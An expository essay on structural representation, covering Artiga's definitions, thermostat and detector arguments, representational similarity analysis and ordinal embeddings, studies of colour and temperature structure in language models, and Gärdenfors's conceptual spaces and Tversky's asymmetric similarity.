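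### Artiga's five definitions

Philosophers introduced structural representation partly to separate real representations from mere detectors, such as a cell that fires when light hits it. Morgan (2014) and Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) object that detectors are structural representations too. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, suggests that the two sides misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "using" a structural correspondence. He distinguishes five definitions, and from the third onwards each adds a condition to the one before.

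| What the definition requires | An example that meets it |
| --- | --- |
| The correspondence explains how the system uses each vehicle | A cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The correspondence explains how the system uses the relations between vehicles | A bee's learned association of a colour with nectar |
| Some component responds to the relation | Neurons that fire in step to show that two features belong together |
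| The system performs various mathematical operations on the vehicles | Matching a stored snapshot to the current view |
| The system uses the vehicles off-line, without current input from what they represent | A rat's place cells when it plans a route |

Some crickets detect the ultrasound of hunting bats and flee. Artiga imagines a cell with two states, on when there is ultrasound and off otherwise. Its firing rate might be 50 times higher when it is on, and the ultrasound might have 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The first ratio then corresponds to the second, and the cricket escapes because each state occurs at the right time. Artiga agrees with the critics that this meets the weakest definition.

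That definition describes our use of maps poorly, however, because we also compare the dots with one another. The cricket, by contrast, doesn't compare the states of its cell. Suppose an injection makes the cell fire 100 times faster when it is on than when it is off, instead of 50 times faster, without making it less reliable. The relation between the two states has changed, but the cricket escapes as often as before.

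Artiga says the same about a light-sensitive cell with many levels of activity. We can explain how the cell works by listing each level with its corresponding light intensity and its effect, without mentioning any relation between levels. Even when the brain contains a literal map, it may not use the map's spatial relations. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One hypothesis is that this arrangement only saves energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If so, we could move the cells without affecting vision, provided that each kept its connections. Likewise, if we swap two units in a fully connected layer of an artificial network along with all their connections, the output doesn't change, so a unit's place in the layer can't be part of an exploited relation.

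A learned association involves a relation that the animal uses. Bees associate sugar with colours and odours more easily than with other stimuli, and the strength of the link between "yellow" and "nectar" is useful because yellow flowers provide nectar. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees there learn to associate pink with nectar and do badly once the paint has gone, while bees beside a sunflower field continue to find food. The test therefore counts the association as used. But an association may be just two connected detectors, so this definition hardly distinguishes structural representations from detectors.

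Shea's account is stricter because it requires a component that responds to the relation itself. Artiga's example is a proposed solution to the binding problem, the problem of how the brain tracks which features belong to the same object. When we see a yellow circle and a green square, the neurons for yellow and for round may fire in synchrony, and other neurons may detect that synchrony. In an experiment on a macaque, two neurons fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the areas they respond to, but not when two separate bars did. The role of synchronous firing in the brain is still uncertain, but if the proposal is right, synchrony corresponds to belonging to one object.

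Firing in step conveys only this one relation, but animals that match snapshots carry out more varied operations. A bee that has found food near a landmark stores the view from that place. Later it compares the stored view with what it sees and moves to reduce the difference, which corresponds to its distance from the food. Researchers disagree about how the bee computes the difference, but their models all involve operations such as subtraction and averaging. The rat's place cells can also fire in sequence while the rat is still planning its route.

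Artiga concludes that none of the five definitions clearly does what its supporters want. The two weakest admit detectors or something close to them. The three stricter ones pick out better examples of representation, but perhaps only because of the conditions they add. For instance, the ability to deal with absent things is a good reason to call something a representation, whether or not it involves a structural correspondence. The added conditions also don't reliably occur together. A body clock can keep time for days without outside signals, so even a detector can work off-line. Artiga accepts that structural correspondences help to explain success, but doubts that using one is what makes something a representation.

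This is a problem for defining representation, but it matters less for deciding which relations a mapping must preserve. If weakening the match between two relations makes a network fail, even though each vehicle still stands for the same thing, then a mapping that doesn't preserve those relations leaves out something that explains the network's success. This is true whether or not we call the vehicles representations.

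### Thermostats and smoke detectors

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the structural match in a detector does not contribute to how the detector works. Facchin summarises their argument with a thermostat whose metal strip distinguishes three temperatures by its length. If the lengths were reassigned so that the longest no longer went with the highest temperature, the thermostat would still work, as long as each length occurred at its new temperature and triggered the right response.

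Facchin replies that the order of the strip's states in time affects whether the thermostat works. If the room goes from 15 °C to 20 °C to 25 °C, but the strip goes from its state for 15 to its state for 25 and then to its state for 20, the thermostat will malfunction. He argues that every detector needs a match between the sequence of its states and the sequence of what it detects. A state indicates a temperature if that temperature is more probable when the detector is in that state than it is in general. If the two sequences had nothing in common, each temperature would be equally probable whatever state the detector was in, so the states would indicate nothing.

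However, this example breaks the match in time only by putting the strip in the wrong state for the current temperature. We can scramble the lengths and leave the pairing intact, but we can't scramble the order in time without breaking the pairing. So the malfunction doesn't show that the order matters in addition to the pairing. The thermostat doesn't respond to the order either, since it reacts to 20 °C the same way whether the room was colder or hotter before. Facchin considers the reply that detectors succeed because they indicate things, not because they share structure with them, and answers that indicating is itself a case of sharing structure. Even if he is right, Shea requires a component that responds to the relation between two of the system's states, and the thermostat has none.

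Facchin argues mainly against Gładziejewski's demanding account, on which a structural representation must meet four conditions: it is structurally similar to its target, the system exploits the similarity to guide its actions, the representation can work without causal contact with the target, and the system can detect errors in it. Facchin thinks that a modified smoke detector meets all four. Suppose fires also produce heavy fumes that stay near the floor, where a detector on the ceiling can't sense them. A capacitor in the detector stores charge while the fire burns, then releases it slowly to keep the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the alarm lasts about as long as the fumes do, although the capacitor never comes into contact with them. A timer corrects false alarms by turning the alarm off if the room hasn't become hotter.

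The capacitor just works as a battery, so Facchin concludes that the four conditions are not enough for something to function as a representation. We could instead accept that the capacitor is a very simple representation. Facchin objects that the capacitor would then become a representation when someone adds the timer, even though the timer doesn't change how the capacitor works. This is a good objection to the condition about errors, but it is less of a problem for Shea, because the alarm depends on the charge at each moment and nothing compares one charge with another.

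Facchin also denies that passing a test like Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's is enough to make something a representation. The position of a gun's firing pin corresponds to that of the trigger, and the gun fires more randomly as this correspondence gets worse, but few people would say that the pin represents the trigger. This example pairs single states rather than relations between states, but Artiga's bees suggest that simple mechanisms can also pass the test for relations. Passing the test is better evidence that a relation matters to a system than that the system represents anything.

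### What a language model uses

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this view to models whose inputs, outputs and training data consist only of text. Researchers had already found matches between such models' activations and things outside language, including the similarities between colours. Williams argues that a model exploits a match only if the relation among its activations affects its later processing (causal sensitivity) and its success depends on how well this relation matches the one in the world (success relevance). For example, distances between neural states in a frog's brain could affect its later processing and happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would lack success relevance because it would not explain how the frog catches flies.

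Williams illustrates causal sensitivity with an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). In one task, they gave a model the capital of France and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They found that certain layers added a vector to the activation vector, which changed the model's output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They then extracted the added vector and used it with other prompts, where it changed the output from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

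In a two-dimensional example, the vector for Poland might be (5, 2) and the added vector (0, 3). Their sum is (5, 5), which later layers turn into "Warsaw". If the vector for China is (1, 4), adding (0, 3) gives (1, 7), which those layers turn into "Beijing". The relation "lies (0, 3) away from" then corresponds to "is the capital of".

However, Williams reports that the intervention often left the answer unchanged but improved the reciprocal rank of the correct capital. This measure is 1 divided by a word's place in the model's ranking of possible next words, so a move from tenth place to second raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

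The experiment shows that a displacement in activation space can affect the model's output, and that roughly the same displacement works for many countries. It doesn't show that the model compares two vectors, since a layer could add a fixed vector without comparing anything. Williams suggests that the model may compute the displacement from France to Paris and apply it to Poland, though he calls this speculative. If he is right, the relation between two vectors would matter, but showing that the model is sensitive to other relations, such as distance in general, would need separate evidence.

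Success relevance is harder to establish for a model that only processes text. The words "France" and "Paris" are related in texts much as France and Paris are related in the world. The model might exploit a match between its activations and these patterns of words, and the match with the world would then be a side effect. To decide which match the model exploits, we need to know what counts as success.

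Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and still wrote that it was Warsaw. A model that answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but would correctly predict what people write. Williams follows Shea in using the system's history to decide which kind of success matters. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and training adjusts the model according to how far its prediction was from the actual token. The adjustment doesn't depend on whether the prediction is true. The task of a model with only this training is therefore to produce probable text.

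Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their preferences to train a second network that scores answers, then use the scores to adjust the model. The raters may be told to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams argues that such a model can acquire the task of giving true answers, because the truth of its earlier answers helped cause its present behaviour. But the feedback can reward truth only as far as the raters know it. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw", so it is unclear whether the model's task is to give true answers or answers that people believe.

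The task also doesn't settle what the model uses to perform it. A model with only pre-training might use the real relations between countries and capitals to predict probable text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could identify the correct capital and then give a wrong one. Williams proposes altering the activations to find out whether a model uses the real relations or the patterns of words. These may well differ, since "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could make the geometry of a layer match either the real capitals or the patterns of words more closely, and see which change improves performance more. They would have to judge a model with only pre-training by how probable its answers are, and a model trained with human feedback to be accurate by whether its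 answers are true.

Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this in *More than Correlation*. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probes associated with the correct location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that both models were only pre-trained, so their answers should have been judged by probability rather than truth. He adds that the researchers didn't compare this effect with the effect of altering a match between the activations and patterns of words.

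A further difficulty also arose for the thermostat. Moving the activation for Tokyo changes its distances from the activations for other cities, but later layers may also process it as a different city. That could cause the models' errors, so the errors don't show that the models use distances. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to rearrange the activations relative to one another while ensuring that later layers still process each one as the same city as before.

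## The view that order is enough

To tell which of two cups of water is warmer, a network needs internal values that rise with temperature, but the gaps between those values can be any size. Suppose one layer stores 1, 15, 50 and 100 °C as their logarithms. A later layer that picks the larger of two stored values will still pick the warmer cup. The network could also sort a list of temperatures or find the hottest by comparing stored values. If a system only has to make comparisons like these, we can stretch its internal scale without losing anything it needs, so it makes sense to require only that rankings match.

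Taking logarithms preserves the order of temperatures but can change which ones are nearest to each other, so a system that judges how similar two temperatures are also needs the right ranking of distances. The view therefore has a weaker version, which requires the right order of values, and a stronger version, which requires the right ranking of the distances between them. Most experiments test the stronger version.

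Neuroscientists also have a practical reason to rely on rankings. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that brain scans may distort the distances between patterns of neural activity nonlinearly, so they prefer to assume that a theory predicts only which distances are larger. *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior* goes further, claiming that only the ranks of distances can be meaningfully compared between two sets of measurements.

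This matters less for artificial networks, since researchers can read their activations exactly. But no one knows how distance in activation space corresponds to difference in meaning, so using ranks is still safer.

### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed the standard method for comparing rankings of distances. They wanted to compare brain activity with computational models, but it is hard to say which unit of a model corresponds to which measurement in a brain. RSA avoids this problem by comparing distances within the brain to distances within the model, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) call the "dissimilarity trick". The method has four steps:

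1. Choose a set of items, such as pictures or words, and record the pattern of activity that each one produces.
2. Compute how different the patterns are for every pair of items. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 18 items give 153 distances.
3. Make the same table for the other side of the comparison, which could be another network, people's similarity judgements or a physical quantity. Then compute a rank correlation between the two tables. Spearman's correlation, for example, replaces each distance with its rank and correlates the ranks.
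4. Shuffle the labels of the items on one side, rebuild that table and compute the correlation again. Many shuffles give a permutation null, the range of scores that wrong pairings produce. The p-value is the proportion of pairings that score at least as high as the real one.

The last step shuffles items instead of individual distances because the distances are not independent. As *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* explains, each distance depends on two items, and each item affects all of its other distances too. If a network has an odd vector for "snow" in a set of 18 words, all 17 distances from "snow" to the other words will be odd.

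The choice of rank correlation can matter too. Kendall's τ_A compares every pair of distances. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both tables, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nili and colleagues recommend it when a theory predicts many ties, such as a theory that only separates living things from objects, because Spearman's correlation can give such a crude theory a higher score than the true one.

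### Four temperatures and six distances

We can apply RSA to the four temperatures by comparing the gaps in degrees Celsius with the gaps between their logarithms.

| Pair (°C) | Gap | Rank | Gap between logarithms | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 15 | 14 | 1 | 2.71 | 4 | 9 |
| 15 and 50 | 35 | 2 | 1.20 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 50 | 49 | 3 | 3.91 | 5 | 4 |
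| 50 and 100 | 50 | 4 | 0.69 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 and 100 | 85 | 5 | 1.90 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 100 | 99 | 6 | 4.61 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 26. For m distances without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)),

which is 1 − 156/210, or about 0.26. The logarithms keep the temperatures in perfect order, but the rankings of their distances barely agree. Kendall's τ is 0.2, since 9 of the 15 comparisons between distances come out the same way and 6 come out opposite.

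There are only 24 ways to pair four temperatures with four logarithms, so we can compute the permutation null exactly. Seven of the 24 pairings, including the correct one, score at least 0.26, so p is 7/24, or 0.29. The exact reverse of the correct pairing, which matches 1 °C with the logarithm of 100 and 100 °C with the logarithm of 1, scores a perfect 1. Taking logarithms compresses the hot end of the scale, so the gaps between the logarithms, read from hot to cold, rank in the same order as the Celsius gaps read from cold to hot. The ranking of distances, like the distances themselves, can't distinguish a scale from its reverse.

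Someone who cares only about the order of values could instead compare the network with evenly spaced items. *Mental models use common neural spatial structure for spatial and abstract content* makes this comparison using brain scans of people who had learned to rank five objects by height or price. In its model of the ranking, the tallest object is one step from the second tallest and two steps from the third. A model like this for four temperatures has distances of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Both the Celsius gaps and the gaps between logarithms have a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with these distances, so in this case the stretching makes no difference. But even spacing is also an assumption about distances, and this model can't detect a reversed scale either. It's simpler to choose a line through activation space in advance and check whether the vectors lie along it in the right order.

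### How rankings fix a shape

Squaring the four temperatures preserves the ranking of all six distances, so RSA gives it a perfect score. That score depends on having so few temperatures. Suppose we add 30 °C, which is closer to 50 (20 degrees away) than to 1 (29 degrees away). Its square, 900, is closer to the square of 1 (899 away) than to the square of 50 (1,600 away), so squaring no longer preserves the ranking. Any added temperature between about 25.5 and 35.4 °C would have the same effect. Each new item adds comparisons, which rule out more and more ways of stretching the scale.

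Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves all such comparisons an ordinal embedding. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) defines it as a mapping φ into a space with coordinates such that, for any four items x, y, z and w,

δ(x, y) < δ(w, z) if and only if ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ < ‖φ(w) − φ(z)‖.

Here δ is the original distance and the double bars mean distance in the new space. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) traces the problem of finding these mappings to work by Shepard in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal in 1964. Psychologists could rank people's similarity judgements but had no distances, and the new methods let them look for points whose distances had the same ranking.

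*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) reports that Shepard imagined a continuous range of items, a case that shows how much a ranking can determine. Suppose we map all the temperatures from 0 to 100 °C onto a line and preserve the ranking of all the distances between them. Since 50 is equally far from 0 and 100, its image must be halfway between theirs. The same argument fixes the images of 25 and 75, then 12.5 and so on. These points come as close as we like to every temperature, and the ranking forces the remaining temperatures into their proportional places too. The mapping can therefore only shift the scale, reverse it, or multiply it by a constant, so the ranking of the distances also fixes their ratios.

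We can always move a finite set of points slightly without changing any comparison. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) describes Kleindessner and von Luxburg's 2014 proof that, under mild conditions, an embedding that preserves the full ranking must place every point within a small distance ε of its correct position, and that ε shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. The whole arrangement can still be shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. The number of comparisons grows very quickly, from 15 for 4 points to 11,628 for 18 points and more than 12 million for 100 points.

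So with enough points, preserving the ranking of distances comes close to preserving the distances themselves, apart from their overall scale. But this result applies to neural networks only with two qualifications.

One condition is that the original and the image have the same number of dimensions. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) states the uniqueness question for mappings from part of a k-dimensional space into another k-dimensional space. Activation space has far more dimensions than temperature. Suppose we place the temperatures from 0 to 100 °C at even intervals around a half circle. The straight-line distance between two points on a half circle always increases with the arc between them, so the ranking of distances is correct however many temperatures we use. But 0 is about 1.4 times as far from 100 as it is from 50, instead of twice as far. The ranking still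 forces equal steps in temperature to be equal steps along the curve, but it doesn't force the curve to be straight.

The result also assumes a perfect ranking, whereas neural networks usually give a modest correlation. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) leaves open how many wrong comparisons a method can tolerate. A correlation also doesn't measure how bad the worst mistake is. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs* describes a measure that does, the largest ratio between two distances whose order the mapping reverses. This ratio is about 6 for the logarithms of the four temperatures, because taking logarithms makes the 85-degree gap between 15 and 100 smaller than the 14-degree gap between 1 and 15.

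### Colour words in BERT and its relatives

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used RSA to test whether language models trained only on text represent colours in a way that reflects how the colours look. They took the 18 English colour terms that people used most often to name a standard set of 330 coloured chips. For each term, they found the average position of its chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that distances correspond to perceived differences. They then compared the distances between these positions with the similarities between the terms' activation vectors in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

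The researchers converted the colour distances to similarities with a formula from psychology, exp(−0.001 × distance²), which reflects the idea that two colours look completely different beyond some distance. Under this formula, similarity always falls as distance rises, so the conversion can't change a rank correlation. Using ranks therefore has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on whether the psychology behind the formula is right.

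When Abdou and colleagues put the colour terms into sentences with identical wording, the best layer of BERT had a Kendall's τ of 0.24, and that of ELECTRA 0.23. Both were significantly above zero, while shuffling the colours gave no significant correlations. Without ties, a τ of 0.24 means that about 62% of pairs of distances have the same order in the model as in CIELAB, against 50% by chance. They found that this loose match came mainly from broad clusters. Violet, for example, was close to purple and pink and far from olive and grey in both BERT and CIELAB, but the rankings within clusters didn't consistently agree.

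Much simpler methods did almost as well on this measure. FastText, which assigns each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and a table of how often each colour term occurs near other words scored 0.17. Simple word statistics therefore capture some of the structure of colour. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched human perception less well, probably because these phrases carry little information about how things look.

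More recent models show stronger agreement, although on different tests. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the matching words. They found that the similarities between the models' vectors for these objects settled into a stable pattern once the prompt contained about 24 examples. On a separate set of word pairs, the similarities from LLaMA3-70B had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText.

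### Water words and temperatures

Abdou and colleagues compared a model with human perception. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two domains inside the same model. It tests whether gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model, arranges words for water, such as "snow" and "boiling water", in the same way as temperatures written as numbers.

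Cowley and colleagues first made a steering vector for each concept by averaging the model's activations over texts that express the concept, subtracting the average over texts that don't, and scaling the result to length 1. Adding a good steering vector to the activations while the model writes will make the concept appear in the text. They made 131 vectors for temperatures from −20 to 110 °C and 18 for water words. The texts for water words contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts for temperatures contained no water words.

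They then compared what they call moves, which are differences between two steering vectors in the same domain. The move from "icy water" to "boiling water", for instance, corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. Subtracting removes whatever the two concepts have in common, such as being about water. To form the moves, the researchers put the water words on three scales from cold to hot:

| Scale | Words |
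| --- | --- |
| Phase | ice, slush, dew, fog, puddle, steam |
| Precipitation | hail, snow, frost, sleet, rain, steam |
| Adjectives | icy, cold, cool, room-temperature, warm, hot and boiling water |

This gave 49 moves between words with different temperatures, and therefore 1,176 pairs of moves in each domain. Cowley and colleagues computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two moves for each pair. They then tested whether pairs of moves that are relatively similar among the water words are also relatively similar among the temperatures. They compared the distances by rank because earlier work had found that cosine distance between concepts far apart in activation space no longer accurately measures how much their meanings differ, but still preserves the order of those differences.

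At layer 10 of the model's 26, the Spearman correlation was 0.62. Over 5,000 shuffles of which word belonged to which temperature, the correlation averaged 0.31, exceeded 0.41 only 5% of the time, and never reached 0.62. The result was almost the same in Fahrenheit, and the correlation exceeded the null at all nine layers tested.

The null is far above zero because two moves that share a starting point tend to be similar in both domains, however we pair the words with the temperatures. For example, if four vectors have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, the moves from the first to the second and from the first to the third have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the first vector. The moves from the first to the second and from the third to the fourth have a cosine of 0. The evidence for a match is therefore the difference between 0.62 and 0.31.

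The two domains don't share a direction for "warmer". The average cosine between a water move and its matching temperature move was 0.07, so they were nearly at right angles. Even within one domain, the moves pointed in fairly different directions, with an average cosine of 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius. A search for a single "warmer" direction would therefore have missed most of the match.

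This is good evidence that the two domains have partly the same arrangement, but it doesn't show that either arrangement matches temperature itself. Cowley and colleagues used real temperatures to pair the words with the numbers and to order each move from colder to warmer, but both sets of distances came from the model. If the model squeezed hot temperatures together in both domains, as taking logarithms does, the domains could still agree perfectly. Many of the steering vectors for temperatures also worked poorly. At layer 10, only 40% of those for Celsius scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the result remained significant when the researchers dropped the weakest 30% of the pairs, so the weak vectors don't seem to explain it.

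### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues also tested three common metaphors. In "argument is war", for example, "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". The texts for the steering vectors used each word only in its literal sense. Another test compared five professions by their shared roles. Between medicine and law, for example, the doctor corresponds to the lawyer, the patient to the client and the clinic to the law firm. The researchers repeated everything with two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. The table shows the number of layers with a significant correlation or, for the professions, how many of the ten pairs passed at each layer.

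| Comparison | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water and temperature (°C and °F) | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Importance is size | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Argument is war | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas are food | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pairs of professions | 2 of 10 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The result for "Ideas are food" is weaker than it appears in the table. One of the metaphor's 12 pairs, "swallow" and "accept", included a steering vector that had no effect at layer 10 of Gemma. Without that pair, the result at that layer was no longer significant. In Qwen, the match disappeared when the researchers dropped the weakest pairs.

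The professions show why a high correlation can mean very little. At layer 10 of Gemma, medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, far above the 0.62 for water and temperature. But 15% of shuffles gave a correlation at least as high, so the pair failed the test. Only medicine with dentistry and law with teaching passed. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions are so similar in other ways that the correspondence between roles is hard to detect, but they accept that the model may treat professions differently.

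The results also depend on which relation the researchers choose. When Cowley and colleagues compared the steering vectors themselves instead of the moves, they still found the matches for temperature and for "importance is size", but "argument is war" now passed only at two layers of Qwen, and "ideas are food" passed nowhere. Whether two domains have the same structure can therefore depend on whether "structure" refers to distances between concepts or distances between changes, even when the vectors are the same.

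### Whether the network uses the ranking

Cowley and colleagues suggest that a model arranges related domains similarly because this makes them easy to compare. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, and that they would need evidence about the circuits that carry out the comparison to show that the model uses the match. The correlation would be just as high if later layers handled each vector separately, as in a look-up table.

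Xu and colleagues come closer to linking structure with success. Across dozens of language models, those whose similarities agreed more with LLaMA3-70B's also did better on tests of understanding and reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.83. We would expect this if the structure helps models succeed. But larger models with more training data tended to agree more with LLaMA3-70B, and they would probably do better on the tests for many other reasons.

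We can learn little from an RSA score about how a network uses its representations. Suppose we rotate all the activation vectors in one layer in the same way and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The distances between vectors stay the same, so a score based on those distances does too. But the later layers were trained on the unrotated vectors, so the network would probably produce nonsense.

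The same problem limits the claim that we can stretch an internal scale without loss. For example, a layer might store temperatures above 0 °C, and a later unit might become active when the stored value exceeds 50. Squaring the stored values keeps the temperatures in order, but 15 °C becomes 225 and wrongly activates the unit. A network trained with squared values from the start could have learned a threshold of 2,500 instead. Stretching is therefore harmless when we compare networks that each learned to use their own scale, but it can ruin a network whose later layers were trained on a different one.

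## The view that distances must be preserved

Suppose a system calls a cup of water cold if its temperature is closer to 1 °C than to 100 °C, and hot otherwise. The border lies at 50.5 °C, so water at 15 °C counts as cold. If the system applies the same rule to the logarithms of the temperatures, the border moves to 10 °C and the same cup counts as hot. Taking logarithms keeps the temperatures in order but changes their relative distances, which the rule depends on. The rule gives the same answers for every temperature and every pair of reference points only if the stored scale keeps all distances in proportion.

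### Concepts as regions

In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) builds a theory of concepts on distance. He represents objects as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as temperature, weight and pitch. The closer two points are, the more similar the objects. Even a space without continuous dimensions can have distances. In a family tree of species, the distance between two species is the length of the path that connects them, so whales are closer to rats than to fish.

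A concept is then a region of the space. Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts, which include the meanings of most simple words, are convex regions. A region is convex if everything between any two of its members is also in it. For example, if English speakers call two shades green, they should also call every shade between them green. Goodman's artificial term "grue", which covers green things observed before a certain date and blue things observed after it, fails this requirement. According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors's two main reasons for convexity are that languages divide the colours into convex regions and that convex regions are easy to learn.

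Gärdenfors also cites a 1961 experiment on American vowels. Two resonance frequencies are usually enough to identify a vowel, and the sounds that listeners heard as the same vowel formed a convex region in a diagram of these frequencies. But the diagram's axes were logarithmic, and a region that is convex on one scale may not be convex on another, because changing the scale of an axis can bend straight lines. The evidence for convexity therefore depends on already having the right scale.

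Convexity requires only a notion of "between". Gärdenfors needs distances when he turns to prototypes, the most typical members of a category. People judge robins to be more typical birds than penguins, for example. If we choose a prototype for each category and assign every point to the nearest one, we divide the space into regions called Voronoi cells, which are convex if we measure distance in a straight line. This would explain how someone who remembers a few typical colours can classify thousands of shades. Categories defined this way depend on distances, as in the example of hot and cold water.

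According to *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018), Gärdenfors uses straight-line distance within a domain such as colour, but adds the distances from different domains. Two fruits that are 3 units apart in colour and 4 in weight are therefore 7 apart overall, rather than the 5 that straight-line distance would give. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* adds that similarity may fall exponentially with distance, so equal drops in similarity may not correspond to equal increases in distance.

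Adding the distances along each axis changes what lies between two points. On a diagram with ripeness on one axis and colour on the other, every point in the rectangle between an unripe green fruit and a ripe red one counts as between them. A convex concept that includes both fruits must therefore include ripe green ones and unripe red ones, even if no such fruit exists. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces* instead proposes star-shaped regions, which only have to include everything between each member and one central point. Hernández Conde also disputes the convexity requirement in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. Both still use distance to measure dissimilarity.

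### Asymmetric similarity judgements

The distance from a to b always equals the distance from b to a. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) argued that human judgements of similarity don't have this property. Tversky asked 69 students which of two phrases they preferred for each of 21 pairs of countries. For one pair, 66 students chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with one group seeing each pair in the opposite order from the other. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

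The effect appears in errors as well as ratings. In another experiment, participants saw two block letters for about a millisecond each and said whether they were the same. One was a standard they knew in advance. Participants wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was part of the other letter.

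Tversky also questioned the triangle inequality, the rule that going from a to c through b can't be shorter than going directly. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He accepted that such examples don't strictly refute the rule, since similarity ratings don't determine how to add two dissimilarities.

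His alternative, the contrast model, replaces points with sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, then

S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A but not B) − β f(B but not A).

Here f measures how noticeable a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose someone knows 3 features that North Korea and China share, 2 that only North Korea has and 7 that only China has, all equally noticeable. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 3.5 − 0.4 = −0.9. The two differ because people pay more attention to the country they are asking about, so the features that only it has reduce the similarity more.

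The asymmetry in ratings has been hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, had 84 students rate pairs on a 9-point scale. When the pairs came only from countries and animals, the average for countries was 5.48 with the more prominent country second and 5.39 with it first, not a reliable difference. A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 other pairs, also found no asymmetry. The effect appeared only when each participant rated both directions, one immediately after the other, and even then the averages differed by only 0.25 points (4.22 and 3.97).

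However, Aguilar and Medin describe another of Tversky's findings that is harder to reconcile with distance. People judged East and West Germany to be both more similar and more different than Sri Lanka and Nepal. If both judgements measured the same distance, the pair judged more similar would also be judged less different. Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive features when they judge difference.

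Others have kept the geometry and added a factor that makes similarity asymmetric. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, multiplies a symmetric similarity by the prominence of the second item divided by that of the first. If the symmetric similarity is 10 and the prominences are 0.8 for North Korea and 1 for China, the similarity of North Korea to China is 12.5 and that of China to North Korea is 8. On six people's ratings of nine countries, this model had an average error of 0.043, against 0.154 for a symmetric model. But it also has an extra adjustable number for each country, so we would expect it to fit better.

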